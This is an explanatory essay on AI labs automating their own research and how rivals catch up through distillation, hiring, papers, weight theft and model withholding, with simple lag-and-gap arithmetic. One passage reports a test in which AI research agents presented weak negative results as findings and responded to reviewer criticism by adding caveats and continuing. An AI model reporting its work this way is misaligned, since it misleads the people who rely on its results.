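# Automated AI researchers inside the laboratories and how rivals catch up

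## How AI companies learn from one another, and what an automated researcher is

Companies that build advanced AI systems constantly learn from one another. Their researchers change employers and publish papers, and companies can see from competitors' products what is possible and train new models on the text those products generate. Some of these companies now delegate a growing part of their research to AI systems that only their own staff can use, and it is an open question whether this will make it harder for rivals to keep up.

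The leader is the company with the most capable system at a given time, and a follower is any company trying to match it. A catch-up channel is any route by which a follower gains knowledge or capability that the leader paid to develop. There are two measures of how far behind a follower is, and one can change while the other stays the same. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader having a capability and a follower having it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's on the same day. If the leader doubles its pace and a follower stays eight months behind, the lag is unchanged, but the gap is wider because the leader now makes as much progress in eight months as it used to make in sixteen.

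### What a follower can acquire

What passes between companies comes in five forms, and different channels carry them.

| What the follower gets | What it consists of | Channels that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something works | Proof that a capability is within reach, without the recipe | Product releases, test scores, announcements |
| The method | Model design, training recipe, preparation of data, results of experiments | Papers, people who change jobs, theft |
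| The model's behaviour | Answers that a second model can learn to imitate | Outputs that the follower collects through the product |
| The weights | The numbers learned in training, which are enough to run a copy on suitable hardware | Voluntary release, theft |
| The people | Experience, judgement, and whatever methods they remember | Hiring |

These ways of learning differ a lot in how much work they leave for the follower. A company that knows only that something works still has to find the method, though it can spend money on the search with more confidence. If it already has the method, it can skip the search but still has to pay for the training. Neither papers nor new hires supply compute, the processing capacity a company uses to run experiments, train models and serve them to customers.

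Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The student learns to answer like the teacher, but the student's developer learns little about how the teacher was built. A student could learn more from the teacher's reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, but companies now mostly hide or summarise these traces.

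A follower that has the weights of the leader's model can run it immediately. Some developers publish their weights, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. But the weights do not include the methods for building the next model. To build that, a follower needs the leader's algorithmic secrets (its unpublished methods, training recipes and experimental results) or the people who know them.

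### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Part of any method is codified, meaning that somebody has written it down in a paper, a configuration file or source code. An outsider who obtains the text gets most of that knowledge. The rest of the method is tacit know-how, which people or teams have but have not written down.

A large training run depends on both written and unwritten knowledge. The size of the network, the mixture of data and the schedule of settings are recorded in files. How to supervise the run for weeks is harder to write down, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a matter of heuristics and improvised interventions. If the model's error rate suddenly jumps in the third week, an engineer has to decide whether to wait, go back to a copy saved before the jump, or look for a faulty machine. She relies largely on having seen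 earlier runs go wrong. A rival would get that judgement by hiring her, but not by stealing the configuration file.

Automation shifts this boundary, because AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) work largely in text. Chan and colleagues point out that these agents leave extensive logs of what they did, which makes their work easier to audit than a human's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the work would ordinarily have taken two to three days. A person who had done it would have taken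 the lesson to their next employer, but much of it is now presumably recorded in a log on Anthropic's own machines.

### The same channels in older industries

Very little on this list is specific to AI. In the 1980s, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked senior R&D managers at American manufacturers how firms in their industry learned about competitors' technology (*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, 1987). They received 650 replies from 130 lines of business, including computers and semiconductors. The managers rated seven methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), once for new production processes and once for new products.

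| Way of learning a rival's technology | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent R&D | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Licensing | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Hiring the innovator's R&D staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Surprisingly, the managers ranked doing their own research as the best way to learn a rival's technology. One executive explained that work on what a competitor had done often helped the firm's own programme in other areas. This evidence suggests that followers need a capable research operation to make use of what leaks from their rivals.

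Reverse engineering was the only method that worked much better for products than for processes, since a firm can buy a competitor's product and take it apart. The managers also rated secrecy as better protection for processes (4.31) than for products (3.57). In AI, a released model is a product and the training recipe is a process. An AI system that does research and never leaves the company is also process technology, because customers see only what it helped to make. That would put it among the innovations that the 1987 respondents found harder to reverse engineer and easier to keep secret, although they rated being first (5.11 for processes) as better protection than secrecy.

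Scores varied widely between industries. For learning about processes, hiring scored 2.7 or less in the lowest fifth of industries and 5.0 or more in the highest fifth. Levin and colleagues also sorted the industries into groups. In one group of 43 lines of business, personal contact mattered most for learning about processes: hiring scored 5.1, conversations 4.8, and publications and meetings 4.6. AI research probably resembles that group more than the average, because its researchers meet at conferences and often change employers.

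Copying took time and money. In 84 of 129 lines of business, the typical answer was that a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major new unpatented process; in only 22 was it less than a year. In 104 of 127 lines, the rival would have to spend between half and all of what the innovator had spent. Information spread faster. Using data from 100 American firms in a 1985 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and that the details of a new product or process leaked out within about a year.

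The survey recorded opinions on a scale with no fixed reference point, and it left out firms without publicly traded securities, which excluded most start-ups. The order of the channels is therefore more reliable than their scores. Mansfield's delays are long by the standards of AI. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, so it would double three times before a company heard of a rival's decision twelve months late.

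### Internal deployment and the degrees of research automation

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". A model can be deployed internally for a few weeks before its release. The withholding delay is the time during which a company uses a model that outsiders cannot yet use. Stix and colleagues expect some of the most capable systems to stay internal for as long as they are in use.

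An automated researcher is an AI system that does AI research that human staff would otherwise do, with or without human direction. The definition is broad, and the effect on rivals depends on which part of the work the system does. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. A company can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

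Anthropic compares the same range to the stages of a career. A junior employee carries out a task specified by someone else, such as repairing a broken button. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An AI system at the first stage saves employees typing, but one at the last stage would replace the people whose judgement rivals most want to hire. Some writers therefore expect automation to narrow the channels through which companies learn from one another.

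There is also a numerical scale, proposed by the research institute Epoch AI and adopted by Anthropic. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through levels where AI assists and then collaborates, up to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

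### How much of the work AI systems now do

Automation has gone furthest in coding. Stix and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems had generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and in 2026 Chan and colleagues put the share at half. Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than their value.

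Claude also does well at experiments with a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size.

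There is less evidence on how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. A second Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test included only cases where the human had chosen badly, it shows that the models improved but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

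In September 2026 Anthropic published an index covering all its research. By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it with full autonomy. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic thus used its own product to grade its use of that product, which is a reason to treat the trend as more informative than the 26% figure.

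In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction, while people set the priorities. The announcement is little evidence that the system can choose what to research. OpenAI's next goal is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Outsiders have trouble checking such statements. In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, yet the 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety does not mention this.

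That last observation comes from an independent test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing hardware, and full web access. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

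The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the human researchers' but dismissed them after trials on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers criticised the design in dozens of rounds, and each time the agents added caveats to the text and carried on. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent and exceeded the length limit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, went much the same way.

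Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues were also still planning runs with newer models, so the result will soon be out of date. But it fits Anthropic's successes, nearly all of which gave the agent a score to raise. The agents did badly where somebody had to judge whether the question had been answered at all.

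METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a later and much closer look at one laboratory. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

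Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not translate into the same speed-up for a company. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

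People remain in charge of the research even at double speed. Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The Indian Express adds that the models behind the speed-up are unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026. This internal deployment matters for rivals because nobody outside Anthropic could buy or query the systems it was using for research, or train on their outputs.

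Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Competitors can therefore read that AI has probably made Anthropic's research much faster, and roughly by how much, but they will have to work out the method themselves or hire someone who knows it.

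## The argument that automation cuts rivals off

The argument that automated research will cut rivals off has four premises. Some follow from automation, while others describe secrecy that a company could choose without automating anything.

1. When AI systems do the research, fewer people know the leader's methods, so fewer can take them to a rival. (Automation.)
2. A company that needs fewer human researchers has less reason to let them publish. (Mostly secrecy. Automation weakens the motive to publish, but a company can stop publishing without it.)
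3. A model that does research well is worth more to its developer inside the company than on sale. (Automation.)
4. Rivals cannot copy what they cannot use. (Secrecy. This applies to any model that a company keeps to itself, for whatever reason.)

If all four hold, rivals learn less of the leader's method from hiring and papers, cannot imitate the outputs of a withheld model, and fall further behind. But companies withheld models before AI could do much research. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished its speech generator, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024, apparently out of caution. And a company could automate all its research and still sell its best model. A growing lag would therefore not be enough to show that automation was the cause.

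### Fewer people and fewer papers

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI company could speed up its research enormously in secret, because AI systems would be doing the work and might keep secrets better than people do. It rejects the common view that this is impossible because hundreds of employees would have to know and AI companies' staff do not take secrecy very seriously. A second essay, *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, explains why the human staff might shrink. People cost far more than AI systems and may slow the work down, so competitors and shareholders would press a company to replace even employees it wanted to keep, leaving far fewer people with any insight into what was going on.

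Both essays describe a later stage than companies had reached in 2026, when people still chose the problems and supervised the agents. A researcher who directs a dozen agents may know about more projects than one who used to write the code for a single experiment. The number of people who know the methods could therefore stay about the same until companies employ fewer researchers.

The trend in publishing is clearer, but it began too early for automation to explain it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Companies now disclose very little of this kind.

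Fist and colleagues nevertheless believe that most or all leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical facts, such as how performance scales with resources. If so, publishing those facts would hardly change anyone's position. They think specific recent breakthroughs may be less suited to publication. If they are right, general knowledge has kept spreading even though companies have published little for several years, and a further decline in publishing would matter mainly for the newest methods. However, this is their judgement rather than a measurement, and it supports their own recommendation that companies disclose more.

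### Why a company might keep its best model

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why companies may reduce external deployment. The first is that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour. If a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, they argue, the income from selling access to its models might soon look small by comparison. The second is that selling the model would give rivals the same help, so a leader might restrict their access and reveal less about its most advanced work.

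In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) make the second point by asking why a company would release an automated researcher that could help competitors catch up. They mention that Google's engineers already have a coding assistant that was trained on the company's proprietary data and is unavailable outside Google.

Compute strengthens the motive, because chips used to answer customers' questions could run research instead. According to Fist and colleagues, leading AI companies already use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve existing ones.

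The argument is weakest on how much a company would gain by withholding its models. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" market, citing a passage from the *International AI Safety Report*. That passage is about a company that sells access to its model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a query costs only a few cents, so the leader can serve a very large market cheaply. This is a reason to release a model widely. Withholding it makes sense only if the company expects to gain something worth more than that market. Stix and colleagues have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. Their evidence that AGI is close enough to change a company's behaviour consists largely of forecasts by executives and a few prominent scientists. Their one example of a company that has chosen to withhold is Safe Superintelligence,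 a start-up that has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier system to itself.

Withholding also has to be fairly strict to work. In a forum post, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If OpenAI sells access to GPT-8, a follower could use it to train GPT-9 without having paid to train GPT-7 or GPT-8. Others replied that OpenAI would probably keep its best research agents internal and sell weaker or more specialised models, or limit how much outsiders could use the best one. That seems the more likely form of secrecy, since a company that sells a weaker model still earns money.

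### Why technological leads usually erode

The historical evidence is mostly against the argument, because rivals invest and imitate, and knowledge spreads. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks what would have to be true for a lead in AGI to last. In a shorter essay of the same name, Sytsma cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as leads that did not last.

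The RAND report models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. One number in the model determines whether a gap in the quality of their AI closes or widens when nothing else acts on it. If the number is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower faster than the leader can build on its advantage, and the gap closes. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years. If the number is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build even better AI, and the gap widens.

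Sytsma estimates how high this number could go if only the leader had automated its research. At present, better software has the same effect as doubling the available compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumes that automation would make this progress four times as fast, so that the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 a year. Only half of that counts towards the general quality of its AI. Of what remains, Sytsma assumes that a quarter persists as a lead after knowledge has spread and rivals have imitated it:

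0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The report rounds this to 0.5, which is well above zero. The quarter matters most because it accounts for everything that leaks through catch-up channels. If half of the speed-up persisted, the result would be twice as high. Sytsma cites evidence for counting half of software progress but none for the quarter, so the model shows how much the result depends on these channels but doesn't establish how much leaks through them. Less of a lead would probably persist between two laboratories in San Francisco than between two rival blocs, because researchers can move between the laboratories more easily.

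Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of the runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Of those runs, 96% involved AI that speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma does not offer the results as forecasts, and the shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. For example, Sytsma let the number that governs the technology gap vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and more than half of that range is above zero.

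### What a catch-up lag consists of

A follower that has only public information to go on passes through four stages before it matches the leader:

catch-up lag = withholding delay + time to notice + time to work out the method + time to train

Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Rivals notice the release the same day, then need three months to work out how the leader did it and three more to train their own model. The lag is 12 months, and rivals have nothing to study for the first six.

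Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long the later stages take. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering, and several companies had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative figure for training. Even a company that understood the leader's method on the day of release would still need that time to train its own model.

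Keeping the best model internal lengthens the withholding delay, and having fewer people and papers to learn from lengthens the time a follower needs to work out the method. Neither affects the training time, which depends mainly on compute. A follower can sometimes skip a stage. An employee hired from the leader may bring the method before the leader has released anything, and a company that steals the weights does not need to train a copy.

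### From lag to gap

The leader's pace of progress turns the lag into a capability gap:

capability gap = leader's pace of progress × catch-up lag

The follower is now where the leader was one lag ago, so the gap is all the progress the leader has made since then, even if the leader's pace changed during that time.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single number, has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024.

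| Leader's pace | Catch-up lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 5 points |
| 30 points a year | 4 months | 10 points |
| 30 points a year | 8 months | 20 points |

In the second row, the gap has doubled to 10 points although no channel has closed. The increase takes four months. Two months after the leader speeds up, half of the lag still falls in the slower period, so the gap is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 points.

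The lag stays at four months only if the follower also doubles its pace, four months after the leader does. If the follower instead continues at 15 points a year while the leader gains 30, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 over the next year, and the follower ends the year eight months behind, as in the last row of the table. This happens without the leader becoming any more secretive. A longer lag is therefore weak evidence that the channels have narrowed, unless the follower had the compute and staff to keep pace.

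Epoch AI argues that a company with more compute could progress faster because it can run more copies of the best AI systems on its own research. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even with an equally good model, a company with a tenth of the compute could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap did not. This argument does not depend on any of the four premises, since it would apply even if the leader published everything.

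Nobody knows how large the speed-up will be. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory becomes about four times as efficient in its use of compute each year. Automated researchers might raise that rate of improvement by only 20%, or they might double it. The essay also considers a tenfold increase but calls it unlikely. If the index rose proportionally faster, a four-month lag would correspond to 6, 10 or 50 points respectively. Those figures are probably too high, because much of the progress comes from more compute rather than better use of it.

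A doubling is plausible for Anthropic, since it matches METR's central estimate of the company's recent progress on well-defined tasks. The evidence for a doubling across the industry is weaker. Fist and colleagues noted in August 2026 that Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration.

### Why public releases can hide part of the lag

Outsiders usually measure a lag from one company's release to another's. The eight months that Fist and colleagues give for Chinese and open-weight models, for example, rest on comparisons of released models. But the true lag starts when the leader first has the capability and ends when the follower has it, whether or not either has released anything:

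lag between releases = true lag − leader's withholding delay + follower's withholding delay

Suppose the leader reaches a capability level in January and releases its model in July. The follower reaches the same level the following January and releases its model in February. The releases are seven months apart, but the true lag is 12 months. The gap between releases understates the lag when the leader withholds its model for longer than the follower does, and overstates it when the follower withholds for longer.

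The error can also hide a change in the lag. If the leader starts holding its models back for nine months instead of six, and the follower still learns nothing until the release, the follower catches up three months later than before. The true lag is now 15 months, but the releases are still seven months apart, so the public index shows no change. If the leader never releases the model, there is no public date to measure from.

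Infrequent releases can also make steady progress inside a company look jumpy from outside, as one comment on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out. If a company released a model every four months and doubled its rate of progress, each release would bring 10 points of progress instead of 5. The gap between the company and its followers would seem to widen suddenly on release day and then shrink as they caught up, even though the company had been advancing steadily.

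### Whether followers can speed up and leaders can afford secrecy

Followers can automate their research too. Working out how a competitor did something takes a lot of coding and experimenting, which is the work AI agents already do best. But the worked example suggests a limit to how much automated researchers can shorten a follower's lag. If the leader doubles its pace to 30 points a year, a follower that wants to stay within 5 points has to cut its lag from four months to two. Epoch AI allows three months for a training run alone, so the follower would have to speed up its training as well as its research.

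The other objection is that companies need the money from selling their best models. Epoch AI describes the cost of research as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, and a company that stopped selling its best models would have to pay for that research some other way. It would also lose some of the benefits of being ahead. Besides AI that improves itself, Sytsma identifies two ways a lead can sustain itself. Widespread use produces data that improves the model, and the income from it pays for more compute. Both require the leader to use its AI well beyond its own research department. Whether a leader can afford to withhold its best model for long enough to hurt its rivals depends on how good a model it can sell in the meantime without helping them much.

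## Researchers who change employers

The argument that automation cuts rivals off begins with the premise that fewer people will know the leader's methods. How much that would slow a rival depends on what researchers take to a new employer and how much of it that employer manages to use.

### What a departing researcher carries

A researcher who keeps to her contract takes no files with her when she changes employers, but she still remembers which approaches failed, which settings work in a very large training run, which former colleagues are worth hiring, and what the company plans to do next.

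Knowing which approaches failed is valuable because companies rarely publish their failures. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising and only one works. A company that tries them one at a time, in random order, needs 5.5 attempts on average. If a new employee can rule out six that fail, without identifying the one that works, the average falls to 2.5. If each attempt takes a month, she saves the company three months on average.

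In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says he thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. He also reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the important Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. It is hard to tell from outside whether they heard about the laws from someone at DeepMind or worked them out independently.

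Knowing a laboratory's plans can be as valuable as knowing its results. A reader commenting on Shlegeris's post points out that people inside a laboratory may be working on an idea years before anyone there knows it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, but the reader considers them a much better guide than social media posts.

Much of what researchers learn at one employer is lawful to use at the next. Trade-secret law protects particular pieces of confidential information, but employees are generally free to take their skill and experience with them. The boundary is hard to police because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, it is enormously difficult to define an item of information sharply and tell it apart from similar ones (quoted in Singh and Agrawal, *Recruiting for Ideas*, 2010). If a recruit remarks in a meeting that she wouldn't bother with a certain approach, she may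 be passing on a secret result or giving a professional opinion, and her former employer will probably never hear of it.

### How much knowledge moves with people

The R&D managers whom Levin and colleagues surveyed in the 1980s gave hiring a middling score as a way to learn a rival's technology. Later researchers tried to measure the effect directly.

Singh and Agrawal used patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier inventions. They matched each patent of an inventor who later changed firms with a similar patent from the same technical class and year. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move, and compared the changes. The count from before the move matters because firms were already citing their future recruits' patents unusually often. If Singh and Agrawal had looked only at citations after the move, they would have attributed this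 existing interest to the hiring.

After the move, the hiring firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by an estimated 202%, from about 0.014 to 0.040 citations a year for each invention. But almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own earlier work. Colleagues who had not collaborated with her accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's role to shrink as her new colleagues learned what she knew, but it stayed large over time.

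This suggests that a company that hires a researcher mostly gets the use of her knowledge for as long as she stays. This arrangement also gives her a strong bargaining position. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add many of them. Singh and Agrawal also acknowledge that their method does not fully establish cause and effect.

Some employers learn more from a recruit than others do. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. The new firm was more likely to gain knowledge from an engineer when it was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what it already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology. A laboratory that has neglected a field of research might therefore gain more from a single recruit who knows the field than a close competitor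 already working in it would.

Studies of IT workers measure productivity instead of citations. *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (Tambe and Hitt, 2014) used online résumés to follow these workers between firms. Over two decades, IT investments by the companies a firm hired them from contributed 20% to 30% as much to the firm's productivity growth as its own IT investments did.

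Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, applied the same method to AI workers. They searched 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related skills and traced the resulting workers from 15,964 employers to 2,189 listed companies. Each hiring company received a score based on where its AI recruits had come from:

score = sum over previous employers of (AI share of that employer's workforce × that employer's share of the company's AI recruits)

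If a company hired three quarters of its AI recruits from a firm where 2% of the staff worked on AI, and the rest from a firm where 10% did, its score would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

The effect was small in absolute terms. The estimate implies that a company with twice the score would sell about 0.35% more with the same labour, capital and materials. But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers in earlier research. Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect relative to the number of people involved was two to three times that of conventional IT.

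They also found that the benefit came mainly from recruits whose previous employers were "flat", with few layers of management, or did a lot of rapid experimentation. Recruits from these employers had broader jobs, with more roles listed in their titles, and received larger pay rises when they moved. The flatness result may partly reflect company size, because Wang and colleagues measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and counted at most 12 levels. A company of 100,000 people therefore always scores as flatter than one of 1,000. The experimentation result does not have this problem, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included both measures.

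A third approach is to track researchers by who trained them. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traces some 22,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers who took jobs in the United States. Companies that employed more of these researchers produced more from the same inputs, and the association persisted one and two years later. The estimates imply that doubling the number of these researchers is associated with about 4% to 9% more value added. The paper reports 6.2% to 13%, but it takes these percentages directly from a logarithmic scale without converting them, which overstates the difference associated with a doubling.

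Baviskar and colleagues do not make a definitive causal claim, because companies that expect to grow may be more likely to recruit such people. Their results are preliminary and concern graduates entering industry more than researchers moving between competitors. Their study and Wang and colleagues' cover only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. There is good evidence that knowledge moves with people, but the size of the effect at a leading AI laboratory is unknown, and an average over thousands of ordinary firms may greatly understate it.

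### Moves between the leading companies

In the summer of 2026, several well-known researchers moved directly from one leading company to another. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic within a month. Lilian Weng then became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded with Mira Murati. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve the next generation of AI. If that report is right, companies are already competing for people who know how to automate research, and their methods can spread when they change employers, as other research methods do.

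Keeping a model secret does not stop researchers from moving to rivals. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. The company has no product for competitors to study, but its former chief executive presumably knows what it was trying to build.

Meta's experience shows that high pay is a poor way to secure this kind of knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025, and that it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October. Axios reports that several of the prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. If the patent evidence is a guide, much of the knowledge Meta had paid for left with them. A researcher who joins OpenAI after a few months at Meta can also tell OpenAI about Meta's recent work.

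Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to compute, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These preferences favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. Hiring can therefore bring knowledge to the leader as easily as take it away, for example if Shazeer brought Google's methods to a company already ahead of Google.

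A departure can narrow the gap even when the recruit reveals nothing, because it slows the former employer, at least for a while. Axios notes that research programmes depend on institutional knowledge and long-standing teams, so frequent departures interrupt projects.

### How many months inside access is worth

Shlegeris tries to estimate how much employees of leading AI companies know that outsiders do not. He compares working at one, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some months from now as an outsider. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. That is close to the median answer of the company employees he asked, though he did not conduct a proper survey.

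Shlegeris gives several reasons why the number is so low. Employees learn the secrets of only one company, and the most interesting information may be at another. They don't see everything at their own company either, although he thinks becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Companies also release models sooner than they used to. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, but Shlegeris believes competition has made such delays difficult to maintain. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after deploying it internally.

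He also doubts that companies have many important technical secrets left, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. He adds in a footnote that the developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, in which case the models' scores would be weak evidence of how much those developers know about the leaders' methods.

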